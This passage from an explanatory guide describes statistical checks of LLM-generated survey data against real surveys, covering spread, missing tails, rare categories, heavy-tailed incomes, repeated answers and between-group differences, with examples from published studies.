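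Respondents placed their own household on a ten-step income scale for their country. Powdthavee calculated the standard deviation of life satisfaction at each step and averaged the ten results, weighting each by the share of people at that step. This average was 2.17 for people. The last column below shows how the spread changes with each step up in income, after dividing every source's figures by its own average.

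| | Average spread within income groups | Spread ratio | Change in relative spread per income step |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.17 | 1 | −0.049 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 0.40 | −0.087 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 0.41 | −0.046 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 0.44 | −0.079 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 0.45 | −0.048 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.075 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 0.76 | −0.063 |

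The spread was therefore 24 to 60% too small. Some of this was to be expected, because the prompt asked each model for the person's most likely answer. The differences between models are hard to interpret because three of them ran with reasoning switched off while Gemini kept its default setting, and Powdthavee left the temperature unspecified throughout.

The models reproduced the pattern of spread across income groups much better than the amount of spread. In all six models, as among real people, life satisfaction varied more among poorer people than among richer people. For real people, the spread was 45% above the average for all groups in the lowest income group and 15% below it at the seventh income step. Claude's was 58% above and 17% below. But Claude's standard deviation for the poorest group was only about 1.4, compared with 3.1 for real people.

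Four of the six models made the decline with income too steep, and a test of the full ten-step pattern rejected equality with the human pattern for all six. The models also got the direction right for unemployment. Among human respondents, the standard deviation for unemployed people was 1.25 times that for employed people (bootstrap interval 1.17 to 1.31), and the models' ratios ranged from 1.12 to 1.38.

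Powdthavee tested whether the models produce this pattern in response to the stated income, because they have learned that poor people differ more. With Claude, removing income from the profiles of 2,000 respondents, 200 from each income group, barely changed the pattern, and the slope went from −0.055 to −0.054. With Gemini and DeepSeek, the pattern became somewhat flatter but did not disappear.

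In another test, Powdthavee gave each of the 2,000 people all ten income levels in turn and kept the rest of the profile fixed. Predicted life satisfaction rose by 0.154 points per step, so Claude was using the income figure. However, the relative spread did not decline steadily as income rose (a slope of −0.001). It was about 21% higher at the two ends of the income scale than where it was lowest.

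The law of total variance may explain this. With one guess per profile, the spread within an income group comes almost entirely from differences between the profiles in that group. When only the stated income is changed, each step has the same 2,000 people, with the same differences in education, work and hardship, so there is little reason to expect the spread to fall steadily. The two regression methods also kept much of the pattern, though neither has a rule for how spread varies with income. The generated data may therefore help a researcher find the groups in which people differ most, but they greatly understate those differences.

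### Expected inflation

Synthetic answers about expected inflation can have the right median but too narrow a range. Dalloul and Pfeifer's working paper, *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, uses the New York survey as one of its references. A 2026 Towards Data Science article by one of the two researchers, *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?*, reports that in 2020 the median household and the median synthetic respondent from Llama-3 both expected inflation of about 3%. But 95% of the synthetic answers fell within a range two percentage points wide, while real answers ran from about −25% to +27%.

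Llama-3 gave the same number in 92% of its answers, so every quantile from 10% to 90% has the same value and the interquartile-range ratio is exactly zero. Giving the model varied profiles based on census data didn't widen the range, and neither did telling it to ignore later events or not to look up statistics. Dalloul and Pfeifer attribute the narrow range to memorized inflation figures, and making the model unlearn them did widen it.

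Rillo's results on the same survey suggest that memory isn't the whole explanation. Rillo gave a smaller Llama 3 model the profiles of 200 survey respondents, usually with an article from a local news outlet, and asked for a new forecast each month. The monthly averages followed the real ones fairly well (correlation 0.76). But the synthetic respondents' forecasts hardly differed from each other, even in months after the model's training cut-off.

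Rillo also split the variation between individuals and months. Lasting differences between individuals explained 47% of the variation in real people's answers but 6% in the model's, whereas the month explained 2% of the human variation and 37% of the model's. Most real respondents who expect high inflation keep expecting it, while the synthetic respondents' answers moved together from month to month. Pooling all the months would count these shared movements as spread and make the sample look more varied than it was in any one month, so checkers should calculate the spread ratio separately for each month.

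### Countries and regions

Group-level values can be checked more directly because each place has a real value and a generated one. For example, a model might generate unemployment rates for five regions.

| Region | Real (%) | Generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 |

Both columns average 8%, and their correlation is almost 1. The fault becomes visible when the checker fits a straight line, generated = a + b × real. The slope is

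b = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)(gᵢ − ḡ) / Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²,

where rᵢ and gᵢ are the real and generated rates for region i, and r̄ and ḡ are their averages. Here b is 55/138 = 0.40, so each extra point of real unemployment adds only 0.4 points to the generated rate. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 would mean no systematic error, while a slope below 1 usually means that the model pulls every place toward the middle.

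The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the spread ratio, so it can also fall below 1 when the spread is right. A model that produced the five correct rates but assigned them to the wrong regions would have a spread ratio of 1 and a low slope. Reporting the correlation and the spread ratio alongside the slope shows which fault is present. The table shows that the correlation alone is not enough. Suchecki and Florès cite a test on the European Social Survey in which naming the country in each profile raised the median correlation between generated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but that correlation doesn't measure whether the generated averages were far enough apart.

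Sampling error in the real figures also lowers the slope. Suppose the true regional averages for life satisfaction have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each real figure is the average of 50 interviews with the same spread as example A. Even a perfect model would then have a slope of about 0.72. Sampling error barely affects national averages based on thousands of interviews.

A low slope isn't necessarily a fault in a forecast, either. Someone who knows only part of what determines a region's unemployment should guess closer to the middle, for the same reason that best guesses for individual profiles fall in a narrow range. The low slope becomes a fault when researchers treat the guesses as data on how much regions differ.

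Plotting the pairs and checking the highest and lowest places individually also helps, because one unusual country can change the result. Powdthavee compared how strongly the spread of life satisfaction falls with income in each country, and Iraq had this effect. Many Iraqi respondents had nearly identical answers for income and life satisfaction, which produced an extreme value in the human data. The correlations between the real and generated patterns ranged from 0.51 to 0.79 across the models without Iraq, and were much lower with it.

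*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), the 64-country study of life satisfaction, shows why the extremes matter. Real differences between countries, adjusted for personal characteristics, spanned 3.1 points, while the models' differences mostly spanned about one. LLaMA's predictions had the narrowest range, at 0.4 points. The paper did not publish a slope, but if the spread shrank as much as the range did, the slope can't have been much above 0.3.

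The models made other errors besides shrinkage. After the adjustment, people in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were clearly more satisfied than Americans, but the models placed all three countries close to the United States or below it. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest real scores, and the models put them only modestly below average. Stretching the generated differences would move Ethiopia in the right direction, but it would move any Latin American country that the models placed below the United States further from its real score.

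These adjusted figures don't show how well the models would reproduce ordinary national averages. The models predicted lower satisfaction for people who were ill or unemployed, and the adjustment removes any differences between countries that result from this. Anyone who wants to publish national averages should therefore calculate the slope from unadjusted scores. The adjusted scores are useful for testing whether the model captures anything about a country beyond its residents' circumstances.

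## Finding missing tails and missing rare cases

A dataset can have nearly the right spread and still lack a tail. In the earlier variant of example A, which raises the scores of the most dissatisfied 5% of people to 3 and 4, the spread ratio is 0.90 and the interquartile range doesn't change. The checker has to count the extreme scores to find out whether any are missing.

### Why a distance can stay small when a tail is gone

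A missing tail involves few people, so it adds little to a distance calculated over the whole sample. If a model got every other income in example B right but placed the 2.2% of households above 300,000 between 200,000 and 300,000, the KS distance would be only 0.022, and the KS test would need about 7,600 values in each sample to detect it. Counting the households above 300,000 is far more sensitive, because the chance of finding none in a random sample of 1,000 real households is about 2 in 10 billion.

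In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain that the KS distance is insensitive to differences at the extremes because both cumulative curves must approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other. One remedy is to divide each gap by √(F(1 − F)), where F is the cumulative share in the reference. The gap at 300,000 then counts as 0.15 instead of 0.022.

Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness with categories. A category with a real share of p and a generated share of zero adds exactly p/2 bits. If 5% of a labour force is unemployed and the model generates only employed people, the total divergence is about 0.025 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

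### Counting the values beyond a cut-point

The basic check is to take cut-points from the reference data and count the generated values beyond them. The *tail ratio* is the generated share beyond a cut-point divided by the real share, so a ratio of 1 means the generated tail is the right size and 0 means it is empty. In example A, 14% of real people score 4 or lower and 21% score 9 or higher, but no generated score falls in either range, so both ratios are 0. In example B, the ratio depends on the cut-point.

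| Income above | Real (%) | Generated (%) | Tail ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 26.2 | 10.1 | 0.39 |
| 150,000 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 | 6.6 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 300,000 | 2.2 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

A tail ratio therefore means little without its cut-point. The checker should choose two or three cut-points before looking at the generated data, and keep them below any top-coding threshold. Limits that matter to the study, such as a poverty line, are often the best choice.

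Comparing the ratios at the two ends helps to identify the fault. A narrow range lowers both ratios, while a shift lowers one and raises the other. If a model rated everyone in example A one point too high, leaving the 10s at 10, 9% would score 4 or lower and 43% would score 9 or higher, giving ratios of 0.64 and 2.05. If one ratio is low and the other is near 1, the model has lost only one tail.

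Tail counts are small, so they need an *exact binomial interval* (the Clopper–Pearson interval). Suppose one of 1,000 generated incomes is above 200,000. The usual formula, the share plus or minus about two standard errors, gives −0.1% to 0.3%, but a share can't be negative. The lower limit of the exact interval is 0.003%, the share at which one or more such incomes would turn up 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 0.56%, the share at which one or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by the real share of 6.6% gives a tail ratio between almost 0 and 0.08, so the generated tail is less than a tenth of the right size.

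The bootstrap works well for the spread ratio but fails when the tail is empty. Resampling data with no tail values never produces one, so the bootstrap interval would run from 0 to 0. The exact interval for zero tail values out of 50 runs from 0 to 7.1%. This excludes the 14% in the lower tail of example A, so 50 generated values are enough to detect the problem.

If the reference is itself a survey, its sampling error matters too. With a generated tail share g from n independent values, and a real share r with standard error SE,

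standard error of ln(g/r) ≈ √((1 − g)/(n × g) + (SE/r)²).

In the earlier Singapore example, 9% of the real sample scored 3 or lower, with a standard error of 1.3 points. If 45 of 1,000 generated scores were that low, the tail ratio would be 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.74. The formula doesn't work when the count is zero, but a cautious checker can instead divide the upper exact limit for the generated share by the lower end of the reference interval.

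### The chance of seeing no rare cases

If a category has a true share of p, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% unemployment, the chance that a sample of 200 people includes nobody unemployed is 0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 28,500, so a synthetic sample of that size with nobody unemployed is strong evidence of a fault. For a category with true share p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing the category at least once, though estimating its share takes many more.

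| True share | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one | Draws for a standard error of one fifth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 225 |
| 5% | 59 | 475 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,475 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 24,975 |

A question with many rare answers needs a larger sample, because each answer has its own chance of being absent. With ten categories of 1% each, 299 draws from the real distribution would miss at least one category about 40% of the time. It takes about 530 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing all ten.

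The same equation can be solved for p instead, to find how common a category could be when none has appeared. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial has had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. If none of 200 synthetic respondents is unemployed, the model's own unemployment share could still be as high as 1.5%. (The exact interval gives 3.7/n for a count of zero, because it is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% error at the upper end.)

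DevelopSense, a software-testing website, applied this kind of reasoning to a list of "random" countries from Gemini 2.5. Of the 195 countries in its reference list, 74 have fewer people than New Zealand, and Gemini's list included none of them. DevelopSense puts the chance of that in a truly random list at 1 in 7,981,849. This shows that the list wasn't a random sample, but we can't infer from it how rarely the model would name a small country in other lists, because the values in a batch are not independent.

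Suppose a model writes batches of 100 people. One batch in five contains 25 unemployed people and the rest contain none, so the overall rate is 5%. In two batches, or 200 people, the chance that none is unemployed is 0.8² = 64%, compared with 0.004% if each person were drawn independently. The rule of three still works if the checker counts independent batches instead of people. If none of 40 batches contains an unemployed person, the rule gives an upper limit of about 7.5% for the share of the model's batches that would contain one.

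Both formulas also don't hold for fixed profiles, because people with different profiles have different chances of being unemployed. The chance of seeing no unemployed people is then (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), with one factor for each profile. If the researcher happened to pick 200 people who each had a 1% chance of being unemployed, a realistic model would return no unemployed people 13% of the time. Asking about the same profiles again doesn't help much if the model nearly always repeats its answers. With five answers for each of 200 profiles, the upper limit would be closer to 3/200 than to 3/1,000. When the profiles come from real survey respondents, it is simpler to compare the model's count with the number of those respondents who were unemployed.

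### No uninsured people in Colorado and Mississippi

In *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis*, Anderson, Von Hoene and colleagues found a missing category in generated health data. They asked two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for records representing the adults of Colorado and Mississippi in 2023, and compared them with a large US health survey, the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System. Each model wrote 6,220 records for Colorado and 3,044 for Mississippi, with answers to 14 questions on subjects such as income, smoking and health insurance. The prompt named the survey and listed the answer codes but gave no percentages.

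The average Jensen–Shannon divergence across the 14 questions was low, at 0.022 to 0.046 bits. Sex, age and exercise were close to the real figures, and both models correctly made Colorado healthier than Mississippi. Insurance had the worst match, at 0.086 to 0.178 bits. Both models greatly underestimated the share of people without insurance, and the GPT-4.1 data contained no uninsured people.

The models wrote 75 records per call, so the rule of three applies to calls rather than records. GPT-4.1's 9,264 records took at least 124 calls. If the calls were independent, at most about 2.4% of such calls would return anyone uninsured, so more data from the same prompt would hardly help.

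Anderson and colleagues then used the records to build a synthetic population for every census tract, a neighbourhood-sized area. Their method, *iterative proportional fitting*, adjusts the weights of the records until the totals for age, sex, race, income and education match the census. It improved the insurance figures overall, and GPT-4.1's divergence for Mississippi fell from 0.178 to 0.121. But it couldn't add the missing uninsured people, because there were no records of them to reweight.

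In the Colorado tract maps, the correlation between synthetic and official insurance rates was 0.59 for the population built from the real survey, 0.22 for Gemini and −0.08 for GPT-4.1. (If everyone were insured, the rate would be 100% in every tract and the correlation would be undefined, so some GPT-4.1 records probably had an answer such as "don't know".) The LLM data did much better on poor health, with correlations of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1. They could therefore help to find the areas with the poorest health but would be useless for planning services for uninsured people.

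Even categories that are common in the real population can be nearly missing from model-written data. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares the jobs in model-written social roles with world employment. Farm, forestry, fishery and elementary workers (people in basic manual jobs) make up 40.2% of the world's workers but only 0.7 to 6.4% of the roles, depending on the model. Professionals make up 10.4% of workers but 26.6 to 62.2% of the roles. World employment may be partly the wrong comparison, since the roles might describe people in rich countries, where few people farm. Even so, researchers who use model-written profiles should check them before asking any survey questions. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), five models wrote personas based on answers to a personality questionnaire, and the personas were disproportionately young, educated, white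 and Western.

### Very large incomes and fortunes

Incomes and wealth have *heavy tails*, which means that a few people have many times the typical amount. The tail often follows a *power law*:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−a) for all x above x_min,

where x_min is the value at which the tail begins and a is the *tail exponent*. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 1.7, the number of people above a threshold falls by a factor of about 3.2 each time the threshold doubles.

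According to *Economic Inequality*, the top 2 to 3% of American incomes in 1935–36 followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.63, and the exponent was about 1.7 in 1997–98. *Evidence for Power-law tail of the Wealth Distribution in India* notes that wealth has lower exponents than income because it is more unequally distributed. Only the top follows a power law. *Exponential and power-law probability distributions of wealth and income* finds that about 95% of individual incomes fit an exponential curve, so the tail needs its own check.

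Example B has too few very high incomes. Among real households, 6.6% have incomes above 200,000 and 0.9% have incomes above 400,000, a drop by a factor of 7.5. A model that learned a lognormal shape could match most real incomes and still produce far too few very rich people.

The simplest measure for heavy tails is the *top share*, the percentage of all income that goes to the richest 10% or 1%. In example B, the richest 10% of real households receive 31.5% of the income and the richest 1% receive 6.3%, compared with 18.9% and 2.7% in the generated data. Top shares from small samples are unstable, because the richest 1% of 1,000 households is only ten households. The real and generated samples should therefore be the same size, and drawing several of each helps.

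A *rank-size plot* shows the whole tail. The checker sorts the values from largest to smallest and plots each value's rank against its size on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line with a slope of −a. The line drops steeply at the high end if the largest values are missing, and it has steps if the model repeats certain figures.

Fitting a straight line to such a plot is not enough to identify a power law. When Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three looked roughly straight. Fitting lines to histograms was even worse. In their tests on data with a known exponent of 2.5, that method gave estimates as low as 1.2, and the error estimates did not reveal the problem.

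A better method is the *Hill estimate*,

a = k / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min),

where the sum covers the k values above x_min. For example, take five incomes above 200,000, namely 220,000, 250,000, 300,000, 400,000 and 900,000. Their ratios to x_min are 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 4.5, and the logarithms add up to 2.92, so a is 5/2.92 = 1.71. The standard error is about a/√k, here 0.77, which is too large for the estimate to be of any use. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 values. They choose x_min by trying different values and keeping the one that gives the smallest KS distance between the data and the fitted law. If x_min is too low, ordinary incomes distort the estimate, and if it is too high, too few values remain.

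Fitting a power law produces an exponent for any data, whether or not they follow a power law. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the estimate depends only on the geometric mean of the values. Five households that all earned 358,700 would therefore also give 1.71. In example B, the exponent is about 2.6 for the richest tenth of the real households and 5.3 for the richest tenth of the generated ones, although neither group follows a power law.

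A goodness-of-fit test shows whether the fitted power law describes the tail. The checker measures the KS distance between the values and the fitted law, simulates a few thousand datasets from that law, and fits a power law to each one in the same way. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if no more than 10% of the simulated datasets lie farther from their own fits than the original data did. If they don't reject it, they also compare it with alternatives such as the lognormal, since several distributions can fit the same tail.

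The reference data should go through this test first. If real incomes don't follow a power law above the chosen x_min, there is no reason to expect generated incomes to follow one, and the comparison has to rely on the tail ratios and top shares. Exponents also can't be compared when the tail is nearly empty. With 0.13% of generated incomes above 200,000, it would take about 38,000 values to get 50 in the tail.

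### GPT-4o's cities, websites and companies

*Can AI Invent Realistic Data?*, from Luxembourg School of Business, summarises a test of heavy tails in data generated by GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and has since replaced several times. It identifies the underlying paper as *Prompt-driven biases in generative pre-trained transformer-generated data*. GPT-4o generated datasets of 1,000 entries for city populations, webpage visits and company figures, repeating each task five times. Natural prompts asked only for realistic data, mixed prompts hinted at a heavy tail, and controlled prompts explicitly asked for a power law.

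| | Exponent with natural prompts | Exponent with controlled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | about 1.65 | about 3 |
| Webpage visits | about 1.68 | 4 to 5 |
| Companies | about 1.63 to 1.68 | about 3 |

Asking for a power law therefore made the tails lighter. If these are tail exponents as defined above, then with a natural prompt the largest of 1,000 cities would typically be 1000^(1/1.65) ≈ 66 times the size of the smallest, but with a controlled prompt it would be only 10 times the size. When plotted, the webpage data from controlled prompts looked like a power law, but they fitted one poorly because the values formed steps and too few of them were extreme.

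Luxembourg School of Business considers the natural prompts more realistic, but its summary doesn't define the exponent, and the conclusion depends on that definition. Many papers, including Clauset and colleagues', report the exponent of the probability density, which is a + 1 and usually lies between 2 and 3. If the table shows density exponents, 1.65 is unusually low, and the 3 for cities and companies is at the edge of the normal range. That would nearly reverse the conclusion for cities and companies, although 4 to 5 for webpages would still be too steep. The natural exponents are also suspiciously similar across three very different subjects, and GPT-4o may have generated all three datasets in much the same way. Comparing each dataset with real cities, webpages or companies would be a better test of both realism and this possible repetition than comparing exponents with a typical range.

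### Invented extremes and impossible values

Models can also produce too many extreme values, or impossible ones, such as an 11 on a scale from 1 to 10 or a person who is both unemployed and in full-time work under the official definitions. Impossible values are errors of format or logic, so the checker should count them separately and leave them out of the tail. Otherwise, a few of them could hide the fact that the tail has no valid values.

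Deleting records with invalid answer codes can create a new fault. Anderson and colleagues dropped every such record to avoid guessing the right code. If a model used a wrong code for "no insurance", this rule would remove the uninsured people. With 14 questions and a 1% error rate on each, it would also discard about 13% of all records. Counting the invalid values for each question shows whether the losses are concentrated in one answer.

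Extreme but possible values need more care because real surveys also contain strange answers, such as the 11,200% inflation forecast in the New York survey. Any rule for removing outliers has to apply equally to the real and the generated data.

A single tail ratio can look correct even when the extreme values are false. Suppose the program that reads the incomes in example B treats 6.5% of them as monthly figures when they are yearly, and multiplies them by 12. The share above 200,000 then matches the real share exactly, but splitting the tail into bands reveals the error.

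| Income | Real (%) | Generated, with unit errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 400,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1.3 |
| All above 200,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The number of real households falls steadily as income rises, but in this data most of the tail lies in the middle band, with a gap below it. Dividing the suspicious incomes by 12 gives ordinary incomes with a median near 60,000, which suggests they were multiplied by 12 by mistake. Reading the original responses confirms this.

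The synthetic people in the tail should also resemble the real people in it. Suppose 80% of real people with the lowest life satisfaction are in poor health, compared with half of the whole population. If only half of the synthetic people with the lowest scores are in poor health, the model has probably assigned low scores at random. If most of them are healthy, well-paid and married, it may have reversed the scale, using 1 for the best possible life. Both errors can give a tail ratio of 1, so the checker should compare the profiles in the tail as well as count them.

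## Measuring repeated typical answers and groups that are too alike

LLM-generated survey data can contain too many typical answers, either across the whole sample or only within groups. Different groups can also be too similar. The checks below count how often answers repeat in the whole sample, then within and between groups.

### Repetition in the whole sample

The simplest measure is the *modal share*, the share of answers that fall on the most common one. In example A, it is 22% for real people and 50% for the generated data. The modal share doesn't show how the other answers are spread. A sample with half its answers on 7 and half on 8 would also have a modal share of 50%, despite having even less variety than the generated data in example A.

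Two other measures use all the answers. If pᵢ is the share of answer i, the *entropy* is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 bits when everyone gives the same answer and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits when ten answers are equally common. The *effective number of answers* is

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

The sum in this formula is the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer. In example A this chance is 14% for real people and 36% for the generated data, so the effective numbers are 7.1 and 2.8. Answers in the generated data repeat about as often as if people chose at random among 2.8 answers. When Llama-3 gave the same inflation figure in 92% of its answers, the effective number was below 1.2.

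The table adds two more cases. One is the earlier variant of example A with too many 7s but the right mean, spread and tails. The other is a set of random answers in which each score from 1 to 10 is equally likely.

| | Real | Generated | Too many 7s | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal share | 22% | 50% | 31% | 10% |
| Distinct answers | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Entropy (bits) | 3.02 | 1.66 | 2.89 | 3.32 |
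| Chance that two people match | 14% | 36% | 17% | 10% |
| Effective number of answers | 7.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10 |

The excess of 7s lowers the effective number from 7.1 to 5.9 but barely changes the entropy, because entropy gives more weight to rare answers. Detecting this fault takes a fairly large sample. With 1,000 values in each sample, the 9-point difference in modal share is about 4.6 standard errors, but with 50 it is only about one.

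All these measures depend somewhat on sample size, so the real and generated samples should be the same size. A random sample of 50 real people in example A would contain about nine of the ten scores, and its effective number would typically be about 6.3 instead of 7.1. The effective number is lower because the formula also pairs each person with themselves. If nᵢ of n people give answer i, replacing the sum with Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)) removes those pairs.

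Incomes need a separate check for repeated exact amounts. Many real people report 60,000, but few share a less round figure. In example B, with incomes recorded to the nearest 100, fewer than one real household in 1,000 would have an income of 62,400. If 40 of 1,000 generated households had that income, rounding could not explain it. Listing the ten most common amounts in each dataset usually reveals the problem. Top-coded averages also create repeated amounts, so the checker should exclude those values.

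Duplicate records are sets of answers that match on every question. Some duplicates are normal in a short questionnaire. If it had three unrelated questions, each with the real distribution from example A, 1,000 people would produce about 1,400 matching pairs. With ten such questions, they would almost certainly produce none, while 1,000 sets of answers drawn from the generated distribution would produce about 18. Real answers to different questions are related, which makes duplicates more common, so the fairest benchmark is the number of duplicates in a real sample of the same size. The comparison should cover only the answers, since two real people can share a profile.

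### Why more variety is not always better

The random answers in the table have the best score on every measure of variety, but they don't match the real data. Their mean is 5.5 instead of 6.79, and their Wasserstein distance from the real data is 1.29 points, compared with 1.14 for the narrow generated data. The target is therefore the variety in the reference data, not the highest possible variety. The measures also don't depend on which answers are common. If every real person's score were subtracted from 11, the happiest people would become the unhappiest, yet all five figures in the table would stay the same.

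When real answers vary little, a model's answers can vary too much. In Keough's study of simulated depression scores, real adults chose the lowest of four options in 74.8% of their answers about symptoms, but the models chose it in only 33.5%. The models also chose the highest option less often, in 0.9% of answers compared with 3.9% for people. We don't know how the remaining answers were split between the two middle options, but we can calculate that the effective number of options was at most 1.7 for people and at least 1.8 for the models. Because the models mostly chose the middle options, their answers to each question were too varied, while their total scores were too close together. Scores of 5 to 9 made up 55% of the simulated totals but only 15% of the real ones.

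A sample can also have more realistic variety but predict individual answers less accurately. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* compares language models with four standard prediction methods trained on real answers. For one outcome, three of the standard methods had spread ratios of 0.48 to 0.53. GPT and Gemini kept much more of the spread but were worse at predicting individual answers.

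Abaskohi and colleagues distinguish models that fail to represent the target distribution at all from models that get its rough shape right but return only a narrow set of values. A low effective number can reveal the narrow set, but detecting a wrong shape requires a comparison with the real distribution.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Hou and Wang use two groups and a yes/no question to show how errors in the mix of people and errors in their answers can cancel each other out.

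| | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, share of the population | 50% | 70% |
| Group 2, share of the population | 50% | 30% |
| Group 1, share answering yes | 30% | 40% |
| Group 2, share answering yes | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone, share answering yes | 50% | 52% |

The overall error is only 2 points, although both groups answer yes 10 points too often. To separate the errors, let p and q be a group's real and generated share of the population, and let μ and ν be its real and generated share of yes answers. Then

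total error = Σ (q − p)ν + Σ p(ν − μ).

The first sum, the error from the mix of people, is 0.2 × 0.40 − 0.2 × 0.80 = −0.08. The second, the error from their answers, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.10. If the researcher corrects only the mix, the overall error grows from 2 points to 10. The correction is still right, because it exposes an error in the answers that the wrong mix had mostly cancelled out.

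A model can get the overall percentage exactly right and still erase a difference between groups. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, 30% of one group and 70% of an equally large group answer yes. A model that gives 50% for both gets the overall figure right but reduces a real 40-point difference to zero. The error in the difference is one group's error minus the other's, so errors of opposite sign add up instead of cancelling.

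Even overall percentages are often wrong on less familiar questions. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, tested THESEUS, a system that simulates individual respondents. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. For *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Verasight asked 2,000 US adults questions submitted by other researchers in December 2025, then generated answers for the same people from their demographic traits. The generated data failed to reproduce the human pattern on both political and non-political questions. If the mix of profiles is right, the average error across groups is at least as large as the overall error, and it can be much larger because errors in opposite directions cancel out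 in the overall percentage.

### Agreement within and between groups

The chance that two people give the same answer can also show whether groups are too alike or too different. The checker calculates it separately for pairs from the same group and for pairs from different groups. Here is an invented example with two equally large parties and a yes/no question.

| | Yes, party 1 | Yes, party 2 | Any two people match | Same party | Different parties |
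|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 70% | 40% | 50.5% | 55% | 46% |
| Parties too alike | 55% | 55% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Parties too different | 95% | 15% | 50.5% | 82.5% | 18.5% |

The overall figures are identical in all three rows, so no check of the pooled sample could detect that the parties are too alike or too different. When they are too alike, two people from the same party are no more likely to agree than two people from different parties. When they are too different, members of the same party nearly always agree.

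Like Suchecki and Florès, *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* reports exaggerated differences between groups and too little variety within them. It attributes this to models treating a group's average tendency as a trait of each member.

### Which groups resemble each other

A survey can have hundreds of groups, and a model can produce the right amount of difference between them but assign it to the wrong groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) measures this error separately. It starts from the survey data and prompts of Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, who in 2025 coined the term *machine bias* for errors that favour different groups depending on the topic and model.

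Boelaert and colleagues used three waves of the World Values Survey from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They sorted respondents into up to 687 groups by country, year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status, and compared their answers on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust with those of language models. The models' answers varied too little between groups. For happiness, the median distance between two groups was 0.115 in the survey but 0.033 in Mixtral's answers. The distance between a group's real answers and the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in the model's errors. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will be most accurate for the groups that happen to hold that view.

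The Population Fidelity framework uses the normalised Wasserstein distance d, which runs from 0 to 1. If sᵢ is the real distribution of answers in group i and mᵢ is the generated one, then

accuracy = 1 − the average of d(sᵢ, mᵢ) over all groups,

adaptability ratio A = median of d(mᵢ, mⱼ) / median of d(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all pairs of groups,

structure ρ = rank correlation between d(sᵢ, sⱼ) and d(mᵢ, mⱼ) over the same pairs.

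An A below 1 means that the generated groups are too alike, and an A above 1 means that they are too different. Structure is high when the pairs of groups that differ most in the survey also differ most in the generated data. The overall score is

(accuracy × min(A, 1/A) × max(0, ρ))^(1/3),

so a zero on any component makes the whole score zero.

da Silva and colleagues illustrate the framework with three equally large groups, A, B and C, whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The first three rows below are their examples. The fourth follows from the same formulas.

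| Generated data | Accuracy | Adaptability ratio | Structure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups get the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences are exaggerated | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B and C trade places | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C trade places | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Accuracy is the same in the first three rows, and the pooled distribution is perfect in all four. In the fourth row, exchanging A and C reverses the order of the groups but keeps the distances between them, so the reversed data get the highest score in the table. Because the framework misses this error, a checker should also compare the groups' averages directly, for example with the slope used earlier for regional unemployment rates.

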